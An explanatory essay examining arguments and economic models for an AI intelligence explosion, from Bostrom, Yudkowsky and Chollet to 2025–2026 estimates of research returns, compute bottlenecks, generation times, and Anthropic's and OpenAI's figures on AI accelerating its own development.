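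In one illustration Bostrom went further and assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Under that assumption, a system becomes a thousand times more intelligent in under 18 months. He based the assumption on the historical doubling of computing capacity every 18 months, which he took to have required roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the pace of chip improvement took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The history of chips is therefore evidence against Bostrom's illustration, though AI software may behave differently.

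### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI can use its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed, which gives it more capacity to think. Yudkowsky called the size of this gain the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

To explain why the size matters so much, he described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

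Self-improvement could slow to a stop. If each improvement makes possible another half its size, the entire series only doubles the original gain. If each one leads to a larger one, the gains keep growing until something else limits them. The time each improvement takes also matters. Yudkowsky compares an investment that multiplies your money by 100 in a year with one that pays 0.1% an hour, which multiplies it by more than 6,000 over the same year if you keep reinvesting. He therefore expects an AI to improve its software first, since building chip factories takes years.

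Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are large comes from human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it kept producing worthwhile improvements in our ancestors' brains. The later stages did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones, and the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This is decent evidence against the view that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. It is weak evidence about how much an AI could gain by redesigning itself, because it comes from a single lineage and a very different process. Yudkowsky concedes that the fossil record gives very little information about the size of the returns.

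People landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but much of that difference comes from language and writing, which let knowledge accumulate, rather than from individual intelligence. Learning to accumulate knowledge may be a gain a species can make only once. Yudkowsky answers that people may have barely started to accumulate it, since they still can't copy a skill from one brain to another or make a thousand Einsteins.

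### Speed, copies and no sleep

An AI at human level could go beyond it without redesigning itself. Developers can run as many copies of a trained system as their computers allow. They can also train one copy and transfer what it learns to the rest, whereas every human child has to start from the beginning. A copy can also run on faster hardware and work without rest.

Suppose that a company has an AI that is exactly as good as one competent human researcher. It runs 10,000 copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person. There are 8,760 hours in a year and a person works about 2,000 of them, so each copy also puts in about 4.4 times the hours. Altogether the company gets

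10,000 × 10 × 4.4 = 440,000

researcher-years of work in one calendar year. A single copy does a forty-year career's worth of work in about 11 months.

The career in 11 months is the more impressive result, because hiring more people can't produce it. Yudkowsky quotes the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He thinks adding more minds helps less than making them faster, and better-designed minds help most. In a chess match called "Kasparov versus the World", Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters.

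So 440,000 is an upper limit, and the real benefit would be much smaller. Identical copies are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. *Lossy self-improvement*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that repetition and loss increase as developers add more agents and computing power. Waiting also limits the gain. Thorstad notes that if a tenth of a process takes as long as before, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster.

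Whether anyone could run so many copies depends on computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply it by 10 billion, enough in principle to run more copies for each one today than there are people alive. They warn that the trend may slow and that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power. But even if the 10 billion figure is a million times too high, there would still be 10,000 copies for each one today.

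They also count large groups of cooperating AIs as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with scaling up existing systems, finding new kinds of AI, and recursive self-improvement. They think of superintelligence as more capable than large organizations of people, so a big enough workforce of human-level copies might qualify. It might not qualify if superintelligence required far better thinking than the best humans can do, because 10,000 competent physicists can't necessarily do what one Einstein could.

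### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines will approach human intelligence, but he denies that there is good reason to expect fast growth to continue until people are orders of magnitude behind. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a few suggestive considerations are not enough. Rapid growth usually levels off as good ideas get harder to find and resources run short. For example, a well-known model from 1960 had the world's population becoming infinite by 2026, whereas the United Nations forecast he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

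His most specific objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the things engineers have been improving. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

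However, whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In the standard chess rating system, every 400 points of advantage multiply a player's odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily improves its odds against any fixed opponent exponentially. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will fail on a logarithmic version of it. Steady rating gains were also enough to take chess programs from losing to amateurs to beating the world champion.

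Thorstad's case is therefore strong against confident predictions of a thousandfold leap in a year or two, but much weaker against the claim that machines will soon be better than people at most intellectual work. That would be far less than an intelligence explosion, yet enough to raise questions about who is in control.

### Does a mind need a civilization?

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, thinks the whole idea of a machine improving its own intelligence is mistaken. In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. He wrote that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. He also argued that no single brain can build an AI, because that takes a civilization, and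 that a superhuman AI would be one more contributor to that civilization.

Yudkowsky responded point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his own organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of Chollet's points was a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems. The reply is that the average includes worlds with no patterns in them, and we don't live in one. Take a coin that may be biased. A simple rule, due to Laplace, is to estimate the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

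(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about two-thirds. It learns the bias of any coin and loses very little if the coin is fair. A human can also spot that a coin is strictly alternating, which the rule can't. So some learners are more general than others in the kind of world we have, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than a human.

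The point about exceptional IQs also fails, because all humans have nearly the same brain design, and the differences between them are weak evidence of what other designs could do. For example, someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would not have predicted that humans could build rockets.

Chollet's argument from culture is harder to answer. MIRI's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed everything humans knew about Go after three days of playing against itself, without using any human games. But Go has exact rules and a computer can play millions of games quickly, which isn't true of medicine or politics. Since 2017, leading AI systems have begun learning from an enormous amount of human writing. If intelligence depends on culture, as Chollet says, these systems already have a good deal of what it requires.

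He also claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI research. Yudkowsky found this startling, and guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster, because they would lose the rest of the speed to waiting for computers. That guess is probably too optimistic. By Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, research could speed up fiftyfold only if at most about 2% of the original time went on things that faster thinking can't shorten. Yudkowsky did assume, though, that the researchers would switch to smaller, quicker experiments.

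Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to work out how much waiting matters. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. The more intelligent an agent is, the more often it picks the best hypothesis available instead of guessing at random, but every test takes the same time whoever chooses it. If an agent picks the best one with probability β, and a fraction r of all the hypotheses are productive, its chance of success at each step is

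β + (1 − β)r

A perfect agent has β = 1 and always succeeds. An ordinary agent with β = 0.1 succeeds at least a tenth of the time, so the perfect agent can never be more than ten times faster. In the simulation, the perfect agent finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and in 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

The ceiling depends on assuming that intelligence only helps scientists choose between tests, but good scientists also invent quicker tests and learn more from each one. Still, the model gives a good reason to expect AI to speed up medicine less than software, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work avoids much of the delay. AI research is mostly digital, although training runs take time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly argues that the need for real-world data would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

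### One machine or a whole economy?

Even people who expect a dramatic acceleration disagree about whether a single project would drive it. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" refers to one AI project suddenly improving itself until it outclasses everybody else, which Yudkowsky thought likely. Hanson expected the improvement to be spread across the economy, with no one system responsible for more than a small part of it.

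Hanson also expected rapid change. He had modelled an economy in which companies could copy scanned human brains and run them as workers, and concluded that it would double every one to twelve months, compared with about every fifteen years now. Yudkowsky objected that the model counted only the number of workers and left out faster, larger and better-designed minds. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean you think it is negligible.

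They also disagreed about method. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the one that followed the invention of agriculture. Yudkowsky complained that everyone who argues from precedent chooses a different one. Kurzweil chose the progress of computer chips, and an online critic chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", none of which has come true. This is a good reason not to put much trust in any single precedent. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about the underlying causes, but in 2013 he had no measurements of the most important one.

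*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that one system can leave its rivals behind only if self-improvement is its fastest way to progress. If it can progress faster by buying chips, data and ideas from others, its advantage will spread to them.

So far Hanson looks more right about this than Yudkowsky. The AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues list come from several rival companies, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, both produced candidate refutations of the same famous conjecture in computer science. No project has left all the others far behind. But progress is still much more concentrated than the economy as a whole, because it is coming from a handful of companies. One of them could still pull ahead once AI can do the research without people.

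The military threat depends partly on whether one project pulls far ahead. If one does, its system might become too powerful for anyone to resist. If the gains are spread across projects, governments have more time to react, but more of them will have the technology.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

The argument from 10% gains assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking minds this way. A highly capable AI may fail at obvious tasks, and an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't show that a system has broad abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues, however, that an intelligence explosion only requires intelligence to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist".

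Chalmers has a more precise answer, which does without intelligence altogether. He replaces it with two capacities:

- **G** is a capacity that amplifies itself. Programming ability might be one, if better programmers can create systems that are better at programming in proportion.
- **H** is a capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. It only has to be linked to G loosely, so that a big enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

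If people can build a system with more of G than they have, and nothing stops the process, G will grow explosively, raising H as well. The argument doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

But this means somebody has to show the link for each H separately. Programming ability could explode while the ability to win a war or negotiate a peace barely improved. Chalmers himself thought scientific ability was more likely to explode than happiness. Recent AI has improved much more at coding and mathematics than at tasks that need judgement, which suggests that some of these links are quite weak. Chalmers points out that the link can also be indirect. An AI that is very good at designing AI but bad at commanding an army might still be able to design another AI that commands well.

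### Which premises are conceptual?

Several parts of the argument are true by definition or by arithmetic, so evidence can't overturn them. An extendible method is defined as one that produces more intelligent systems when it is extended. If each generation improves on the last by a fixed ratio, intelligence will eventually pass any given level. Bostrom's fraction is a definition. Whether the argument needs a single scale of intelligence is also a conceptual question, and Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't need one.

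The other premises are empirical. Machine learning has to keep working above human level, as it already has in some fields. Its returns must not shrink too quickly, and the evidence on this from evolution conflicts with the evidence from computer chips. Progress in designing AI also has to improve other abilities, which seems to be true of some but not others. Whether anybody will stop the process depends on people's decisions, which can't be settled by studying machines.

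That this would happen soon is a further empirical claim, because 49 generations could take a year or a century. The speed depends largely on the generation time, which is how long one full cycle of self-improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as a neglected but pivotal part of the problem.

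## How fast could a cycle of self-improvement run?

Most attempts to put a speed on self-improvement start from one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is how fast that level is rising, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent r controls the feedback, or how much faster AI improves once it has become better. The equation gives a definite rule for how effort and difficulty change as AI improves, which Bostrom's fraction left open.

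If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If r is between 0 and 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and, mathematically, A becomes infinite on a definite date.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. For any r other than 1, the solution is

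A(t) = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r))

and for r = 1 it is e^t. Three nearby values of r give these results:

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 98 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the highest figure is less than 25% higher than the lowest. Measurements of AI progress are not precise enough to detect a difference that small, so early data would not show which column matched reality.

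Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, works through equations of this kind in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. A model with an asymptote must break down before reaching it, but can still be a good guide for much of the way there.

### Where the exponent comes from

Nothing in the first equation explains why r should have one value and not another. Recent models derive it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technological progress in general:

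dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols stand for two reasons research produces less than its funders expect.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. Teams working at the same time make some of the same discoveries and have to coordinate. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

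The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy improvements. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises whenever β is above zero. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, unless more researchers join. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in chip research. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that technology grew exponentially anyway because the population did too.

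AI changes the calculation because the researchers become software. Suppose AI can do all of the research, and let A measure its efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power supports. If the company has computing power C, then

L = CA

Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

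If C stays fixed, this becomes the first equation, with 1 + λ − β as the exponent. The exponent is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give an exponent of 1.2, which is the explosive column in the table. If the two values are swapped, the exponent is 0.8.

### Eth and Davidson's estimates

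In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for data on which side of this line AI research falls. They also use the letter r, but for a different quantity, the returns to research. This is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

In Jones's equation, the returns to research are λ/β. If research labour and software both grow at steady percentage rates, the software growth rate δ L^λ A^(−β) is constant. This requires L^λ and A^β to grow equally fast, so A has to grow λ/β times as fast as L. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns are 1.5, while the exponent in the first equation is 1.2. Both numbers exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

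Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after 2 months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need 3 months to write the 6 papers, and then four AIs need 4.5 months to write the 18, so progress keeps slowing down. Now suppose the number of papers rises only by half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series adds up to 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

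To estimate the returns from real data, they compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. The cost of running one halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins fell. They settled on a doubling time of roughly six months for efficiency in both training and running language models. Efficiency had improved more slowly in image recognition and faster in translation and game playing. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, which puts the returns above 1.

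Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares their range with later and earlier estimates. Davidson and Houlden made one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) made two in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ege Erdil and colleagues made an earlier one in 2024, using computer chess.

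| Estimate | Evidence | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

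Most of the central figures are above 1, but every range except the one for language models reaches down to 1 or lower. Tadepalli's own figure is only 1.07. It is based on the assumption that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, and it is the ratio of the logarithms of those two numbers.

The data behind these estimates are poor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Ho and Whitfill, for instance, measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. The article also points to a likely upward bias, because computing power grew very fast in the same years and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger machines. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's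 main training, which would push the true figure up.

### From returns to dates

Chan and Winter's co-authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Eth and Davidson. The team averaged Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

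This calculation starts after AI has taken over all the research, and it assumes that the returns stay constant and nothing else slows progress. It also uses a strange value of λ. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which is the opposite of duplicated effort. If we keep the same ratio but cap λ at 1, β becomes about 0.72, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months, about six months later than the original forecast. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the returns.

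Progress could still be fast with returns below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where returns are only 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This counts as a fizzle because each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still gets about 30 times better in less than a year. If returns are 3, the later doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and so on, and the total time stays under three months however many doublings follow.

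What happens in the first year after AI takes over the research depends as much on the size of the initial jump in speed as on the threshold, which matters more later. The threshold alone therefore doesn't separate a dangerous future from a safe one, although people often treat it as if it did.

### More researchers or better ones?

In the derivation above, A stood for efficiency. In that model, the number of AI researchers explodes, while each one stays as good as it was at the start. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

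Tadepalli objects that if only the total quantity of research labour matters, then some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Hardly anyone who has worked in research would believe this.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the AIs finish their own tasks quickly but then have to wait for people to finish the rest. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

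Tadepalli measures capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with data on how long tasks take people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, above the threshold of 1, while the efficiency returns are the 1.07 in the table. Both were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs come from noisy historical data and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

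Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and its growth rate was the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurement could settle much of this argument.

The capability figure has its own weakness because it uses the time horizon. Ord points out that a measure of this type can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time between a machine's mistakes becomes infinite once its success rate on the tasks in the test reaches 100%. An AI with an infinite time horizon could still be bad at creative work or at learning from a few examples.

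### Ord's point about generation time

The equations so far assume that improvement is continuous, as if every discovery instantly made all the AI researchers better. In reality, a company has to design, train and deploy a new model before that model can help with the next one. In a paper published in August 2026, Ord examines what happens to the mathematics when each cycle takes time.

His main result is that if the generation time is fixed, there can be no vertical asymptote, however strong the feedback. The total at any given date is finite because only a finite number of cycles fit in before then, and each adds a finite amount.

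Growth can still be faster than exponential. If the gains in the explosive case from the first table (r = 1.2) take effect only once every three months, A grows by 25% in the first quarter and more than doubles in the twentieth. At the end of year five it reaches about 2,400, whereas in the continuous version A became infinite by then. The growth is still accelerating at that point, but there is no date at which it has to end.

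To get an asymptote, the cycles must become shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a case like this in 1985. Computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI takes over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes them one year. The third takes half a year, and so on:

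2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

At year four, the speed of the computers becomes infinite.

An asymptote requires the cycles to shorten fast enough that their total time stays finite. If the second cycle takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is never an asymptote. If they take a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth as long as the first, and so on, the total never exceeds about 1.65 times the length of the first cycle, so an asymptote is possible.

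Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. So suppose that in Solomonoff's example they stop shrinking at three months:

| Doubling | Time it takes | Finished at year | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2-fold |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4-fold |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8-fold |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 16-fold |
| 5th | 3 months | 4 | 32-fold |
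| 9th | 3 months | 5 | 512-fold |

The improvement by year four is now 32-fold instead of infinite. Four doublings a year from then on bring the total to 512-fold by year five. Without feedback, a doubling every two years would have given a 4-fold improvement by year four and less than 6-fold by year five.

Ord expects a real explosion to have roughly three phases. Growth would be faster than exponential while AI was taking over the work and the cycles were getting shorter, then exponential but still very fast, and would finally level off as the technology approached its limits. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year.

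Three months is a realistic starting estimate for one cycle, since Chan and colleagues report that training runs for leading models can take that long or longer. Some feedback loops are much faster. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but if the model itself doesn't change, the possible improvements would probably run out soon. Other loops are much slower, since a new method of making chips can take decades to develop.

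Companies could also shorten training runs. They usually use efficiency gains to train a more capable model in the same time, but they could train an equally capable one faster, or keep improving an existing model instead of starting again. Nobody has shown how far this can go. Runs would have to become much shorter to bring back the asymptote, but even slightly shorter runs would make progress faster than the table above shows. With a floor of six weeks instead of three months, for example, there would be eight or nine doublings a year.

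### Can thinking replace experiments?

The analysis so far has included only labour as an input to research, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If every good idea needs a big experiment, a million extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computers. Many sceptics consider this the main obstacle to an explosion driven by software alone.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious the compute bottleneck is. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, or how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can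 make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, like bakers and ovens, and the scarcer one limits production.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only the familiar condition that λ is greater than β. If it is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

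Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, of staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for training. They analysed the data in two ways:

- **Raw computing power.** The elasticity is 2.58, so labour can easily replace computing power.
- **Experiments near the frontier.** This version assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the company's largest models, so experiments get more expensive as the models grow. The elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but statistically this one is no different from zero, which would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

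The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need computers for. Neither result is secure. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they concede that the estimate "could be badly wrong". In the first version, the elasticity fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

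Even if the inputs are complements, there may be room for a large speed-up first. In a post with almost the same title, Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, even with no extra computing power. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, the formula for this ceiling is

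maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity. At 0.83 this gives roughly 30, at 0.5 it gives 2, and at zero it gives 1, which is no speed-up at all. So the word "complements" covers everything from a revolution in AI research to no change, and the data are not nearly good enough to narrow it down.

The strongest reply to the compute objection is that good researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If they can reliably predict the behaviour of a large model from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind does not affect whether an explosion happens. But AI researchers that kept getting better at such predictions would keep easing the compute limit. The reply has some historical support, because computing power per researcher has changed enormously without progress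 stalling for lack of computing power or researchers.

On the other side, Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains at large scale than at small scale. Researchers who tested it only on small models might have underrated one of the most important ideas in the field. If many future breakthroughs are like this, clever thinking will not replace large experiments.

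The compute objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that an explosion could continue for many doublings on a fixed set of chips, but a much weaker reason to doubt that automated research could go several times faster than today's research.

### Chips and electricity

Chips also limit how many AI researchers there can be at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a researcher up to a working day. That works out to 20 million AI researchers, though they say the number could be ten times higher or lower.

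That workforce would be possible only if an AI matched top researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such AI may need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, so that 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The company would also have to divide its chips between running the AI researchers and running their experiments.

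A software explosion wouldn't have to wait for new power stations, because a fixed set of chips draws roughly the same power however good its software is. Once the software gains run out, faster growth requires more chip factories, data centres and generating capacity, which take years to build even if AI designs them.

Software gains must run out eventually. Eth and Davidson point out that only a finite number of programs can run on a given set of chips, so one of them has to be the best. They also note that signals take time to travel through the hardware. Nobody knows how far today's software is from these limits. Davidson and Houlden make this distance one of the main parameters of their simulation, along with the returns to research and the size of the initial speed-up.

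The distance to the limit has a big effect on how powerful AI finally becomes, but a much smaller effect on how long people have to prepare. In the version of Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor, a limit about a thousand times above the starting level would stop growth early in the sixth year. A limit a million times above the starting level would allow only another two and a half years of growth.

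## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Most estimates of how fast an intelligence explosion could run start from a day when AI does all the research. That day hasn't come, but AI can take part in its own development long before then. People use "self-improvement" for at least three different things:

- **Assistance.** A researcher decides what to do and uses AI to write code, find bugs or explain results.
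- **Running set experiments.** A researcher supplies a goal and a way to measure success, and an AI agent works out how to get there.
- **Designing a successor.** AI chooses the goals, does the research and builds a better model without human help, and the better model then does the same.

The leading AI companies now routinely use AI to help develop new AI. Researchers have also observed AI agents running predefined experiments, sometimes far better than people do, but nobody has reported an AI designing its successor on its own.

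### Anthropic's figures

The most detailed data come from *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published in June 2026. By May of that year, the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

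Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

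Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes didn't bring the next model four years closer.

The evidence from set experiments is more impressive. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run 4 times faster. The size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can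 be improved, so Anthropic does not train its real models 52 times faster as a result. But the comparison with people is fair, since they get the same code and goal.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model would score 0% if it only matched its weak supervisor and 100% if it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power.

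The agents designed every experiment themselves, which makes this the closest of Anthropic's examples to independent research. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

### 64% of 129 moments

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement, which it regards as the main thing its AI still lacks. It picked out 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

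The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the best model won 64%. These were all moments where Anthropic's staff had made a poor choice, so the results don't show that AI has better research judgement than they do. Anthropic reports in a footnote that the models won only about 20% of the time in the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong.

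Suppose that every decision is like one of these two sets. If a fraction x of the decisions are detours, the model wins overall with probability

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x)

This reaches one half only when x is about 0.68, so the model would match the researchers only if they went wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions. That seems unlikely for people who built one of the world's best AI systems. The rise from 51% to 64% is still decent evidence that models are getting better at these decisions, although the judge was itself a Claude model.

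### Three agent-days for every human day

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

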